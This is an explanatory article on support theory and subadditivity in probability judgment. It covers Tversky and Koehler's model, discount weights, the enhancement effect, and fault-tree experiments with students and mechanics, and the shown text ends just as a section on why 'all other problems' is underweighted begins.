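# Support theory, unpacking and subadditivity in probability judgment

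## How the wording of an event can change its judged probability

Subadditivity is the tendency to give an event a lower probability than the total given to its parts when people judge each part separately. In a standard example about causes of death in the United States, one group of participants put the probability of death from a natural cause at 58%. Another group gave 18% to cancer, 22% to heart attack and 33% to other natural causes, for a total of 73%. These three categories cover all natural causes, so the second group's total was 15 percentage points higher for the same event.

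The psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed in *Support Theory* (1994) that wording matters because people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, whereas most earlier accounts assumed that people attach them to the events themselves. They argued that a more detailed description of the same event usually receives a higher probability. Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, compare this to the way the same coastline measures longer on a more detailed map.

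### What probability theory requires

Two rules make the 58% and the 73% incompatible. The first is description invariance, the rule that an event has the same probability however anyone describes it. Hadjichristidis, Sloman and Wisniewski (2001), in *Judging the Probability of Representative and Unrepresentative Unpackings*, note that all normative models of probability judgment (models of how people ought to judge) assume it. Probability theory assigns probabilities to events, which are sets of possible outcomes. "Death from a natural cause" and "death from cancer, a heart attack or some other natural cause" describe the same set of deaths, so they have the same probability.

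The other rule is additivity, and it concerns disjunctions, which are events joined by "or". If A and B cannot both happen, the probability of "A or B" is the probability of A plus the probability of B. If they can both happen, simple addition counts the overlap twice, and the full rule takes it out again:

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)

Suppose 20% of patients have one condition, 20% have another and 5% have both. Then 35% have at least one of them. Adding the two 20% figures gives 40%, which is too high even if each judgment is accurate, because patients with both conditions are counted twice. Experimenters who study subadditivity therefore use a partition, a division of the possibilities into cases that do not overlap and leave nothing out. "Natural" and "unnatural" form a partition of causes of death, as do "cancer", "heart attack", "other natural causes" and "unnatural causes".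 "Cancer" and "heart attack" alone do not, because people also die of other things.

For the natural causes, the two rules give a line with two equals signs:

P(natural cause) = P(cancer or heart attack or other natural cause) = P(cancer) + P(heart attack) + P(other natural cause)

The left-hand equality follows from description invariance and the right-hand one from additivity. Participants' answers gave 58% for the left end of the equation and 73% for the right end, so at least one of the equalities failed, but these two figures alone do not show which.

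A conjunction is an outcome that needs several things to happen, joined by "and". It can never be more probable than any of its parts. For example, death from cancer before the age of fifty is at most as probable as death from cancer. An outcome that could come about in any of several ways is a disjunction, and it is at least as probable as each of those ways.

A packed description names an event without listing its components, as "death from a natural cause" does. An unpacked description lists some or all of them. If it lists only some, a residual category such as "other natural causes" or "none of the above" completes the list. Superadditivity is the opposite of subadditivity. It occurs when the judged probabilities of the parts sum to less than that of the whole, or when listing components lowers the judgment. For example, Hadjichristidis, Sloman and three other colleagues had found in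 earlier work that students gave a higher probability to "death from a natural cause" than to "death from asthma, the flu, or some other natural cause", although both descriptions cover the same deaths.

### How consistent people can produce inconsistent groups

In the causes-of-death example, the researchers gave each group one version of the question and compared the groups' averages. No single participant had to defend both 58% and 73%, so the contradiction appears only when the two groups' answers are compared. Each person's own answers can still add up to 100%. Someone who answers 58% for natural causes can give 42% for unnatural ones, and someone who gives 18%, 22% and 33% to the three natural categories has 27% left for unnatural causes.

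Random assignment makes that comparison fair. If chance alone decides who sees which version, the groups should on average have similar knowledge and beliefs, so a large difference in their answers has to come from the wording or from chance differences between the groups. A statistical test gives an idea of how unlikely a difference at least that large would be if the wording had no effect.

Redelmeier and colleagues tested this with 59 house officers (hospital doctors in training) at Stanford University. They read about a 22-year-old actress with twelve hours of pain in the lower right part of her abdomen. Half, chosen at random, gave probabilities for gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The other half's list also included appendicitis, a kidney infection and pelvic inflammatory disease. The researchers told everyone that the patient had exactly one condition, so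 their probabilities should add up to 100%.

With the short list, doctors gave "none of the above" an average probability of 50%. With the long list, they gave the three added diagnoses and the remaining "none of the above" a combined average of 69%, although these cover the same possibilities. Most of the extra 19 points came from gastroenteritis, which fell from 31% to 16%. Each doctor's probabilities could add up to 100% even though the probability of gastroenteritis depended on which list the doctor had received.

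The groups arguably did not have the same information, because a question itself conveys information. A doctor who reads "appendicitis" on a form may reasonably suppose that whoever wrote the form thought appendicitis worth asking about. Redelmeier and colleagues accept that this may contribute to the effect, but they give reasons for thinking it cannot explain all of it.

Their best evidence comes from a study of 52 expert physicians at Tel Aviv University, who read about a 67-year-old man in hospital after a heart attack. Each physician judged the probability of just one of four outcomes. The average judgments were 14% for dying during the admission, 26% for leaving hospital but dying within a year, 55% for living between one and ten years, and 69% for living longer than that. The four outcomes cover every possibility without overlapping, so the averages should total 100%, but they total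 164% (95% confidence interval 134% to 194%). The physicians knew that colleagues were judging other outcomes, which should have made them less likely to take the question as a hint that their own outcome was probable.

The researchers then gave the same case to 149 medical students in Toronto. Half judged the probability that the man would survive the hospital stay, and half the probability that he would die during it. If people inflate the probability of whatever a question asks about, both answers should be too high. The averages were 78% and 21%, a total of 99%, whereas the earlier split into four possibilities had totalled 164%. The comparison is imperfect because the two groups were students in one country and experts in another, but it still counts against the idea that asking about an outcome inflates its judged probability. Redelmeier and colleagues add that the effect also appeared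 in non-medical experiments whose participants knew that the possibility they were judging had been picked at random.

A difference between groups doesn't show whether any one person's judgments are incoherent. In *The Enhancement Effect in Probability Judgment*, Koehler, Brenner and Tversky (1997) tested this by asking every participant every question. They told 115 Stanford students and staff about college students who were all majoring in economics, political science, psychology or sociology, and who had each taken a particular course, such as statistics or French literature. For every combination of course and major, participants judged the probability that a student who had taken the course had that major, making sixteen judgments in all. The researchers scattered the questions and changed the students' names between them so that participants wouldn't feel obliged to make four answers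 total 100%. The instructions did point out that giving a student a 35% chance of one major means giving a 65% chance of some other major. Only 7 of the 115 participants produced totals of 100% or less. The inconsistency therefore also occurs within individuals, at least when the questions are far enough apart that their connection is easy to miss.

### Incoherence and inaccuracy

Judgments are incoherent if they cannot all be true together, and a judgment is inaccurate if it does not match the world. The causes-of-death answers are incoherent, so at least one of the four figures is inaccurate, but we can't tell which from the arithmetic alone. The 73% total may be right, and the people who answered 58% may have forgotten some diseases. Or 58% may be right, and the figures for the separate diseases may be too high. The true share could also be 90%, in which case both 58% and 73% are too low.

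Probability judgments can also be coherent but inaccurate. Suppose someone estimates that 5% of deaths are from natural causes, with 1% from cancer, 2% from heart attack and 2% from other natural causes. These estimates are consistent with probability theory because the parts add up to the total, but they are far too low, since most deaths are from natural causes.

The correct answer can be looked up for causes of death, but not for many other events whose probability people care about. Tversky and Kahneman (1983) observe that people who know different things must be free to assign different probabilities to the same event, so no single value is correct for everybody. Outside cases like random sampling, probability theory restricts how probabilities may fit together without determining their values. Psychologists therefore rely heavily on tests of coherence, which can reveal an error in a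 set of judgments even when the right answer is unknown, though they don't show which judgments are wrong.

Judged probabilities can sometimes be checked against actual frequencies. Redelmeier and colleagues compared the physicians' judgments about the heart attack patient with published figures on how such patients fare, and they report that all four groups overestimated the frequencies. In this case the separate judgments of the parts were too high, but a mismatch between a whole and its parts does not always mean that the parts were misjudged. The abdominal pain experiment, for instance, does not establish whether 50% or 69% was the better figure for the diagnoses missing from the short list.

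### Two operations that share the name "unpacking"

Researchers use the word "unpacking" for two different things that one can do to a question.

One way to unpack an event is to reword its description. One group judges the packed description and another judges an unpacked one. Each person gives a single probability for the whole event, so researchers don't add up separate judgments of its parts. Hadjichristidis and colleagues cite an experiment by Yuval Rottenstreich and Tversky in which people gave "homicide" a lower probability than "homicide by an acquaintance or by a stranger". When the packed description gets the lower judgment, as it did here, this is called implicit subadditivity.

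Researchers can also unpack an event by asking people to judge each component separately, then adding the answers. Eva and Brooks (1999), in *Generating Support*, illustrate this with causes of death. The probability of dying from pneumonia, cancer or a heart attack, judged as one item, tends to be lower than the sum of three separate judgments, a pattern called explicit subadditivity. Both conditions name all three causes, so naming them cannot explain the difference.

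Support theory predicts both, as Koehler and colleagues set out, which gives judged probabilities an expected order:

packed description ≤ unpacked description judged as one item ≤ sum of the components judged one by one

One group put the probability that a death was due to natural causes at 58%, while a second group's separate estimates for cancer, heart attack and other natural causes added up to 73%. The difference could come from naming the causes, from judging them separately, or from both. To measure each effect, one would ask a third group a single question about "cancer, a heart attack or some other natural cause". An answer of 60% would mean that naming the causes had added 2 points and judging them separately 13. An answer of 71% would reverse those shares. People who cite the example as proof that mentioning causes makes an event seem more likely are assuming that the third group's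 answer would be above 58%.

The difference matters in practice because errors accumulate in a sum. If each of three separate estimates is 5 points too high, the total is 15 points too high, and with ten such estimates it is 50 points too high. *Surprisingly Rational* (2012), a paper on random noise in probability judgment, reports that the amount by which the summed parts exceed the whole grows reliably with the number of parts. Errors don't add up this way when a single question is reworded, because the person still answers with one number, which cannot exceed 100%, however many components the question mentions.

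The evidence is also stronger for separate judging than for rewording. Separate judging produced the physicians' total of 164%, and totals above 100% for 108 of 115 people in the study of college majors. The results for rewording are less consistent. Hadjichristidis and colleagues point out that Rottenstreich and Tversky predicted implicit subadditivity in three problems and found it in two.

Rewording can change what people do. Redelmeier and colleagues described a woman with lupus, fever and a headache to 148 medical students and asked whether they would order a CAT scan of her head. One version said that many diagnoses were possible, "including sinusitis". The other named four more serious conditions alongside sinusitis. Of the students who read the short version, 20% recommended the scan, compared with 32% of those who read the long one. Both versions described the same symptoms, and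 the students did not estimate any probabilities.

The terms are not always used so strictly. *Medicine in words and numbers*, a survey comparing scales for expressing medical probabilities, uses "subadditivity" when the probabilities given to a full set of diagnoses add up to more than 100%. It uses "unpacking effect" when the diagnoses included in "other" on a short list together get a higher probability when a long list names them separately. This second measure, like the test with the actress's abdominal pain, adds up separate answers, so neither isolates the effect of rewording. In all three of the survey's patient cases, the totals exceeded 100% with both short and long lists, and the excess was larger with the long lists.

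People use both operations to estimate the probability of a catastrophe caused by artificial intelligence. Some list the routes by which it could happen and combine their probabilities, while others list the steps it would require and multiply the probabilities of those steps. Does the same process explain why a long list of routes inflates the estimate and a long chain of required steps deflates it?

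## How support theory turns evidence into a probability

Support theory treats a probability judgment as a comparison between two descriptions. The focal hypothesis is the description whose probability someone wants to know, and the alternative is the description that competes with it. If exactly one of them must be true, the judged probability of the focal hypothesis A against the alternative B is

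P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

The comma in P(A, B) means "rather than". The support for A, written s(A), is the strength of the evidence a person finds for A, and s(B) is the support for B.

*Subjective Probability of Disjunctive Hypotheses* (Brenner and Koehler, 1999) uses the example of Joe, who may or may not fly to Miami this year. A person judging the probability that he will go looks for support for two descriptions, "Joe will fly to Miami this year" and "Joe will not fly to Miami this year". Perhaps Joe has a sister in Miami but hates airports. If the support comes to 60 for the trip and 40 against it, the person divides 60 by the total of 100 and answers 60%.

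The theory leaves open where support comes from. Narens, in *A Foundation for Support Theory Based on a Non-Boolean Event Space*, quotes Tversky and Koehler's examples. Support can rest on data, such as the homicide rate, or on resemblance, as when people judge whether Bill is an accountant by how well he fits the stereotype. It can depend on how easily examples come to mind, so that someone who readily remembers oil spills finds more support for a new one. It can also consist of arguments, for instance that a guilty defendant would not have reported the crime. Because the formula calculates probability from support, any error caused by misleading evidence carries over into the probability.

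Support is not itself a probability. It has no upper limit, and the supports for A and B need not add up to any particular number. Only their ratio counts, which is easiest to see by rewriting the formula in terms of odds:

P(A, B) / (1 − P(A, B)) = s(A) / s(B)

Support of 6 against 4 therefore gives the same 60% as support of 600 against 400. So someone who has followed two evenly matched tennis players for years should give each player a 50% chance of winning, and so should someone who has never heard of either.

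Narens (2003), in *A theory of belief*, argues that a person may reasonably hold a weaker belief when an even split comes from ignorance. He multiplies the ratio by a second factor, which can reflect how well the person understands the uncertainty. If that factor were 0.8 for each of two unfamiliar players, the belief in each would be 0.8 × 50% = 40%, and the two beliefs would total 80%. Support theory has no such factor, so it requires the two answers to total 100%.

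### Why two opposite answers add up to 100%

This requirement is binary complementarity, and it follows from the formula in one line. Swapping the focal hypothesis and the alternative changes the numerator but leaves the denominator alone:

P(A, B) + P(B, A) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)) + s(B) / (s(A) + s(B)) = 1

The result holds whatever the support values are, including badly mistaken ones.

Both questions must use the same two descriptions, though. Suppose one group judges the probability that Joe will fly to Miami, against the alternative "Joe will not fly to Miami", and answers 60%. Another group judges the probability that Joe will either drive to Miami or not go at all. If the longer description raises the support for not flying from 40 to 60, while the support for flying stays at 60, the second group's answer is 60/120, or 50%. The two groups' answers total 110%, although they concern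 an event and its negation. Each group on its own still satisfies binary complementarity.

Some other theories of belief allow the judgments of a hypothesis and its negation to total less than 100%. In Glenn Shafer's theory of belief functions, a person with little evidence can put only a little belief in each and leave the rest uncommitted. Koehler and colleagues point out that, in this theory, the total for a set of competing hypotheses should be at most 100% and should approach 100% as evidence accumulates. Standard probability theory requires a total of exactly 100%, however many hypotheses there are. Support theory predicts 100% for two hypotheses and usually more than 100% for separate judgments of three or more.

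Pairs of judgments often total about 100%, as they did when the Toronto students judged whether a heart attack patient would survive his hospital stay, although experimenters have also found exceptions. *The Binary Additivity of Subjective Probability Does not Indicate the Binary Complementarity* argues that asking for a number may help to produce these totals. A person who answers on a scale from 0 to 100 has to divide the scale between two hypotheses, which draws attention to the one the question did not ask about. Someone who merely feels fairly sure of something may never weigh the other side so evenly. Binary complementarity could therefore hold for numerical answers but not for how certain people feel.

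### What a list adds to support

The formula alone does not say that listing components raises a judgment. For that, support theory needs a further assumption about support. Suppose A is a packed description, and A1 and A2 are two components that do not overlap and together cover everything in A. Tversky and Koehler assumed in 1994 that

s(A) ≤ s(A1 or A2) = s(A1) + s(A2)

The inequality means that a packed description has no more support than an unpacked description of the same event. The equals sign means that the support for the unpacked description is the sum of the support for each of its components.

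"Joe will fly to Miami" could be unpacked as "Joe will fly to Miami for business or for pleasure". If the business trip has support of 50 and the pleasure trip 30, the unpacked description has support of 80, compared with 60 for the packed one. If the support for not flying is still 40, the judged probability rises from 60/100, or 60%, to 80/120, or 67%.

Listing components of the alternative lowers the judged probability of the flight. If the packed description of the flight keeps its support of 60 and the description of not flying goes from 40 to 60, the probability drops from 60% to 50%. Unpacking both sides gives 80/140, or 57%. The probability rises only when support for the flight grows proportionally more than support for the alternative, so a longer question doesn't always produce a higher answer. If unpacking raised support on both sides by a third, the probability would not change.

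The size of the change also depends on the starting probability. Listing the two kinds of trip multiplied the support for flying, and therefore the odds, by 4/3, which raised a judgment of 60% by almost 7 percentage points. The same proportional increase would raise a judgment of 5% to only 6.6%, and a judgment of 95% to 96.2%.

Three years later, Yuval Rottenstreich and Tversky replaced the equals sign with another inequality in *Unpacking, Repacking, and Anchoring* (1997):

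s(A) ≤ s(A1 or A2) ≤ s(A1) + s(A2)

They made the change because they had found explicit subadditivity, which the equality could not account for. Someone who reads "homicide by an acquaintance or by a stranger", for example, may give the phrase less support than they would give the two kinds of homicide in total if asked about each separately.

One of the two explanations Rottenstreich and Tversky proposed is repacking, in which people mentally recombine the listed components. For example, someone reads about business trips and pleasure trips to Miami, thinks of them as "any trip to Miami", and judges that instead. Complete repacking would lower the support in Joe's case from 80 back to 60, so the list would have no effect.

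The other explanation is anchoring. People start from their estimate for one component and adjust it upwards for the others, but not far enough. A person might start with the business trip's support of 50 and add only 20 for the pleasure trip instead of 30. The total is then 70, and the judged probability is 70/110, or 64%. This is between the packed judgment of 60% and the 67% that the 1994 version predicts.

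Under the 1994 assumption, packed descriptions would have to account for the whole 15-point gap in the natural-causes example, because adding up separately judged components produces no excess when every question also lists the components of its alternative. The 1997 version allows separate judging to contribute to the gap. Rottenstreich and Tversky kept the first inequality from the 1994 theory and added the second. Narens considers the evidence for the first much weaker than the evidence for the second.

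### Why separate judgments of several cases exceed 100%

In an election where four candidates each have support of 30, someone judging whether the first candidate will win weighs that candidate against "someone else will win". This alternative is a packed residual, meaning that it covers the other three candidates without naming them. Under the theory's assumptions, its support is at most 90, the sum of the support for those three candidates.

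Koehler and colleagues measure the shortfall with a discount weight, w. It is the support for the packed residual divided by the summed support of its parts:

w = s(not A) / (s(B) + s(C) + s(D))

If w is 1, the residual keeps its full support of 90, so each candidate gets 30/(30 + 90) = 25% and the four judgments total 100%. If w is 0.5, the residual's support falls to 45, so each candidate gets 30/(30 + 45) = 40% and the total is 160%. The total can exceed 100% without anyone overrating a candidate, because each judgment takes one candidate as the focal hypothesis and underweights the other three in the residual.

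The total also depends on the number of cases. With n equally supported cases and the same w throughout, the total is n / (1 + w(n − 1)). For ten candidates and a w of 0.5, the total is 182%. As the number of candidates grows, it approaches 1/w, which is 200% here. With two candidates, "someone else will win" refers to one person, so there is no packed group to discount, w is 1, and the theory predicts a total of 100%.

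Narens reports a survey by Craig Fox and Richard Birke (2002), who asked 200 practising lawyers in November 1997 how Paula Jones's sexual harassment case against President Clinton would end. Each lawyer judged the probability of one outcome. The median was 20% for a judicial verdict and 75% for any other outcome, which adds up to 95%. Other lawyers judged specific non-verdict outcomes, giving 85% to a settlement, 25% to dismissal, 19% to withdrawal of the claim and 0% to a grant of immunity by the legislature. Together with the 20% for a verdict, these add up to 149%.

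The lawyers who judged a settlement gave it a probability of 85%, while others gave all the non-verdict outcomes together only 75%, although these include settlement. Support theory attributes this to how the outcomes were packed. The first group weighed settlement against a packed alternative containing verdict, dismissal and withdrawal, while the second group judged a packed description that included settlement.

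As with the Toronto students, a general bias towards whatever the question asks about does not explain such totals. Brenner and Koehler note that when people judge one case against a single alternative, such as whether one candidate rather than another will win, their judgments typically total 100%. Totals exceed 100% when the residual combines several cases, as the theory predicts.

### When evidence fits every possibility

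The discount weight need not be the same for every question. If it were, doubling the support for all the candidates would change nothing, because the 2 would cancel from the top and bottom of the formula. Koehler and colleagues proposed instead that w falls as the focal hypothesis gains support:

w = 1 − b × s(A), where b is greater than zero

They reason that a strong focal hypothesis discourages people from thinking through the alternatives. If there are good reasons to believe that a student is majoring in psychology, people may treat "not psychology" as a single vague category. If psychology looks unlikely, they start to consider other majors one by one, such as economics, political science and sociology.

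If b is 0.05 and four majors each have support of 2, then w is 0.9, each major gets 27%, and the total is 108%. If each has support of 7, w falls to 0.65, each gets 34%, and the total rises to 136%. Every major is now judged more probable, even though the evidence favours none of them over the others. Koehler and colleagues call this the enhancement effect. Probability theory rules it out because exactly one of the four majors is correct, so any probability one gains must come from the others.

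Their study of college majors tested the prediction. A separate group of 46 Stanford students rated how closely each course was related to each major on a scale from 0 to 10, and these ratings served as a measure of support. Statistics and Western Civilization had average ratings between 5.78 and 8.73 for the four majors, while French Literature and Modern Physics had averages between 1.63 and 3.50. As predicted, the probabilities assigned to the four majors added up to more when a student had taken one of the closely related courses. The difference was far too large to be due to chance.

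Another possible reason for this result is that people reverse the question. A person asked how likely a statistics student is to major in psychology may instead consider how likely a psychology major is to take statistics. The answers to the reversed question can be high for all four majors, because students in any of them might take statistics. Koehler and colleagues examined this possible confusion in one of their five experiments, and their formula for w fitted the judgments well in all five.

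They also found the effect with a murder story that had five suspects. Readers judged the probability that each suspect was guilty, once with little information against anybody and once with more information that made all five look more suspicious. The sum of the five probabilities was higher with the additional information, even though the suspects were the same.

One discount weight for the whole residual is a simplification, since people may neglect some of its members more than others. Brenner and Koehler therefore gave each member its own weight:

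s(not A) = w(B) × s(B) + w(C) × s(C) + w(D) × s(D)

Suppose three rival candidates have support of 50, 30 and 10, and people apply weights of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2. The residual then has support of 45 + 15 + 2 = 62 out of a possible 90, so the overall w is about 0.69. Two people could have the same overall w but neglect different candidates. One candidate's weight can even exceed 1, as long as the other weights are low enough to keep the residual's support below the sum of the candidates' separate support.

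Brenner and Koehler illustrate the idea with a popular incumbent who faces three challengers. People who judge the incumbent's chances may think of reasons the incumbent could lose, such as a rumour about business dealings, without asking which challenger would benefit. People who judge the weakest challenger's chances are more likely to consider each rival individually. In four experiments, the weights depended both on the member and on the residual it belonged to, and a model built on this accounted for nearly all the variation in the judgments. Brenner and Koehler stress that the weights summarize the outcome of a judgment, and they don't suppose that people deliberately mark down each candidate.

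### Reminding and salience

Support theory gives two reasons why naming a component should add support. The first is memory, because a list may remind people of possibilities they would otherwise have missed. The second is attention, or salience, because people may give more weight to a possibility they already had in mind when they see it in print.

Rottenstreich and Tversky's study of trial verdicts shows how reminding could work. A trial that does not end in a guilty verdict can also be described as one that ends in a not-guilty verdict or a hung jury, meaning a jury that cannot agree. People gave the second, unpacked description a higher probability. Anyone who had thought only of acquittal would have had another possibility to consider after reading "hung jury". But the result doesn't prove that people had forgotten about hung juries, because readers who remembered them might still have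 given them more weight after seeing them mentioned.

The study of college majors better separates the two explanations. Participants knew all four possible majors, yet nearly all of them gave probabilities that added up to more than 100%. Forgetting may have played a part as they worked through sixteen scattered questions, but it is unlikely to have been the main cause. Something about weighing one named major against an unnamed group of three must have reduced the group's support.

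The 46 students who rated courses and majors also rated how closely each course was related to the social sciences as a whole. For French Literature, this rating was 3.36, while the average for the four separate majors was 2.80 and the highest was 3.50, for sociology. For Modern Physics it was 2.44, also very near the highest rating for a single major, 2.46. Koehler and colleagues suggest that students judged the whole field by whichever major fitted the course best. If people also judge the support for a residual by its strongest member, the remaining members will contribute little. This evidence is only suggestive, because a scale that stops at 10 cannot represent the sum of several high ratings, and because the whole-field rating for Statistics was much closer to the average than to the maximum.

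If a list worked only by reminding people of possibilities, it should have little effect on experts who already have those possibilities in mind. Making the possibilities more salient could still affect them. In both accounts, an additional component can add support but never reduce it, so the theory cannot explain a list that makes an event seem less likely, as happened when students read about asthma and the flu.

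### Probability questions, frequency questions and hints

In their cause-of-death study, Tversky and Koehler also compared judgments of probability and frequency. Some people judged the probability that a randomly chosen death had a given cause, while others estimated the share of all deaths that had that cause. Both questions have the same correct answer, but *Support Theory* reports that subadditivity was more pronounced for probabilities than for frequencies.

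This difference fits the theory if frequency questions lead people to do some of the unpacking themselves. Someone thinking about all the people who die in a year may picture them in groups, such as those who die of cancer and those who die of heart attacks. A question about one unidentified death gives less reason to do this. But frequency questions only reduced the effect, and Koehler and colleagues' formula for w also fitted well in an experiment where participants judged relative frequencies instead of probabilities.

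In another study, Tversky and Koehler addressed the possibility that participants might take a question as a hint about its answer. They chose the focal hypothesis at random, in a way participants could see. Each person took the last digit of their own telephone number and estimated the percentage of couples with exactly that many children. Someone whose number ended in 3, for example, estimated the percentage with three children.

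Participants had no reason to think that a telephone number contained information about family size. The true percentages of couples with zero to nine children must add up to slightly less than 100%, since a few couples have ten or more, but the estimates added up to more than 100%. The effect therefore doesn't require hints from the questioner, though hints may still enlarge it in other experiments.

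This study does not show whether people failed to think of the other family sizes or thought of them but gave them too little weight. It also does not test whether rewording a question is enough, because the total comes from adding separate estimates.

### Can support be measured separately?

The theory risks being circular. If researchers can infer support only from the probabilities people give, the formula can fit almost any single judgment. A judgment of 70% would just mean that the support for the hypothesis and its alternative was in the ratio 70 to 30. The theory is more informative if researchers can measure support in some other way and then use it to predict the probabilities.

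Koehler and colleagues describe two ways to measure support. Researchers can ask directly how strongly the evidence favours a hypothesis, but participants may not distinguish this from a question about probability. Researchers can also ask about a natural stand-in for support, such as how strong a sports team is. People are then clearly not just repeating their probability judgments, but researchers have to assume that the stand-in is the right one.

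Basketball suits the second method because fans have opinions about the strength of every team. In *A Strength Model of Probability Judgments for Tournaments*, Koehler (1996) asked NBA fans to rate the teams and judge the probable results of upcoming games. His model assigns each team one strength and calculates the judged probability that a team will win by dividing its strength by the combined strength of the two teams playing. Support theory doesn't require a team to have the same strength in every game. Each game has its own pair of hypotheses with their own support, so the theory allows a fan to think that team A will probably beat B, B will probably beat C, and C will probably beat A.

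If each team has a single strength, that pattern is impossible, and the probabilities for two games can predict the probability for a third. If A is twice as strong as B, and B is three times as strong as C, then A is six times as strong as C. The fan should give A a 67% chance against B, B a 75% chance against C, and A an 86% chance against C. A fan who gave the first two probabilities but gave A only a 70% chance against C would contradict the model, though not support theory or probability theory.

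In *Strength of Evidence, Judged Probability, and Choice Under Uncertainty* (1999), Craig Fox found in a related study of 50 basketball fans that their ratings of team strength were closely tied to the probabilities they gave. Because the ratings were separate from the probabilities, this link is better evidence for the formula than probabilities alone could provide. Brenner and Koehler cite Fox's results for both of the theory's main predictions. When fans judged one team against another, the probabilities added up to about 100%, but their separate judgments across a whole field of teams added up to more.

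A rating of 80 need not represent exactly twice as much support as a rating of 40. Researchers can allow for this by raising the ratio of the two ratings to a power, k, before they convert it into a probability:

P(A, B) / (1 − P(A, B)) = (rating of A / rating of B)^k

Ratings of 80 and 40 give the higher-rated hypothesis a probability of 67% when k is 1, 80% when k is 2, and 59% when k is 0.5. The two probabilities add up to 100% for any k, but a larger k pushes them further from 50%.

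*Variants of uncertainty influence extremity of probability judgments* uses support theory to explore why the same difference in evidence might lead to more extreme probabilities in some situations than in others. It proposes that people give more extreme probabilities when they think a question has a definite answer that they could in principle know than when they think the outcome depends on chance. For example, two basketball fans could agree that one team is twice as strong as another, but the fan who believes the better team nearly always wins would give that team a higher probability of winning than the fan who thinks basketball is mostly luck.

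## What experts miss when a cause is left off the list

If someone deletes a cause from a list that ends with "all other problems", that cause still operates in the world. Its whole probability should therefore move into this residual category, and the remaining entries should not change:

residual on the short list = residual on the full list + probabilities of the deleted causes

Suppose a full list gives 40% to one cause, 30% to a second, 20% to a third and 10% to "other". If the third cause is left off the list, "other" should rise to 30%, and the first two causes should stay at 40% and 30%. Support theory predicts a smaller rise, because people tend to discount causes that are folded into "other".

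The shortfall matters to engineers because they assess complex systems with fault trees, diagrams that sort possible failures into branches. One such tree shows how radioactive material could escape from nuclear waste buried in salt. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980) point out in *Facts vs. Fears* that these analyses involve a good deal of judgment, since someone has to decide which branches to include and how much each one matters.

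### Why a car will not start

The same three psychologists, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, had already tested whether people notice what is missing from a fault tree. In *Fault Trees* (1978, reprinted 2012), they gave college students a tree of reasons why a car might fail to start and delay its driver by at least a minute. The full tree had six named branches and a seventh called "all other problems". The students estimated how many of every 100 such delays each branch caused. Two other groups saw pruned trees, each with three of the six named branches missing. The researchers told everyone that the named branches probably did not cover all the possibilities.

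| Branch | Full tree (93 people) | Starting, ignition and mischief removed (29 people) | Battery, fuel and engine removed (26 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26.4% | 43.2% | – |
| Starting system | 19.5% | – | 35.7% |
| Fuel system | 19.3% | 30.9% | – |
| Ignition system | 14.4% | – | 34.3% |
| Other engine problems | 7.6% | 11.6% | – |
| Mischief | 5.1% | – | 7.3% |
| All other problems | 7.8% | 14.0% | 22.7% |
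| What "all other problems" should have been | 7.8% | 46.8% | 61.1% |

The first pruned tree left out branches to which the full-tree group had given a total of 39 percentage points. Students who saw the pruned tree gave "all other problems" only about 6 points more than the full-tree group had. The rest went to the battery, the fuel system and the engine, although the students had no new reason to blame any of them. They gave 14% to everything unlisted, less than the 19.5% that the full-tree group had given to the starting system alone.

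If people forgot the missing branches completely and stretched their remaining answers to fill 100%, they would divide each remaining full-tree figure by 0.611. That gives 43.2% for the battery and 12.8% for "all other problems". The students' actual averages were 43.2% and 14.0%, so they behaved almost as if the missing branches did not exist. Those who saw the second pruned tree did slightly better. Their residual was 22.7%, compared with 16.7% under complete forgetting, but still far below 61.1%.

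The figures in the bottom row are sums of the full-tree group's estimates, not measurements of why cars fail, and those estimates could be wrong. Perhaps the full tree made people exaggerate ignition trouble, in which case the correct residual for the first pruned tree would be below 46.8%.

Because the students had to divide 100 delays among the branches, their answers also don't measure how often they thought cars fail to start. A second study by Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein replicated the first result and also measured this. People who saw a pruned tree judged a starting failure from any cause to be less likely than people who saw the full tree did. An incomplete list can therefore lower the estimate for the whole event as well as distort the shares of its causes.

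### What mechanics did with the same tree

College students may not know much about cars, so the researchers repeated the study with professional mechanics, who averaged about 15 years of experience. Thirteen mechanics saw the full tree, and sixteen saw the one without the starting, ignition and mischief branches.

The mechanics with the full tree gave 10.8% to the starting system, 24.8% to ignition, 2.5% to mischief and 6.0% to "all other problems". On the pruned tree, "all other problems" should therefore have received 44.1%, the sum of these figures, but the second group gave it 21.5%. The first group had given more than that to ignition alone. The mechanics in the second group had years of practice and almost certainly knew that ignition systems fail.

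Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics as almost as insensitive to the omissions as the students, but their figures suggest that the mechanics did somewhat better. About 41% of the deleted probability went to the mechanics' residual, compared with 16% for students who saw the same pruned tree. Part of that difference could be chance because there were so few mechanics, but *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, which compared experts and laypeople on pruned fault trees, found a similar pattern. People who knew more about the subject were more accurate and less biased than those who knew less, though they still adjusted too little for the missing causes.

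The mechanics blamed the battery for 41% of failures, and the students blamed it for 26%. The mechanics' figure is probably more accurate, given their work, but there is no count of actual breakdowns to check either figure against. Cars that reach a garage may also differ from cars that only delay their drivers by a minute.

### Splitting a branch and adding detail to it

A tree can also distort judgments when it leaves nothing out. Fischhoff and colleagues kept the same problems in the tree but grouped them differently. For example, they split the ignition branch into ignition and distribution systems, or merged the starting and ignition systems into one branch. People attributed about 30% more failures to a set of problems when it appeared as two branches rather than one, so a set that received 20% of failures as one branch would receive about 26% as two.

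People who saw only the name of a branch assigned it about the same share of failures as people who saw its individual problems listed.

Splitting a branch makes people judge its components separately, whereas adding detail only changes how the branch is described. On a simple reading of support theory, the detail should have raised the branch's share too, because it names components people might otherwise neglect.

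Support theory might be able to explain this result. If a more detailed tree expands every branch, support for each may grow by a similar proportion, so their shares will hardly change. People may also repack the details and judge each branch as a whole. Even so, the result offers little evidence that a longer description alone makes an event seem more probable. The 30% increase from splitting also has another possible explanation, which is that people may start by dividing the total evenly among the branches they see.

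### Forgotten causes, unclear categories and trust in the list

People might assign too little probability to "all other problems" for at least three reasons, not all of which involve forgetting. In *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, Russo and Kolzow (1994) tested availability, ambiguity and credibility against each other.

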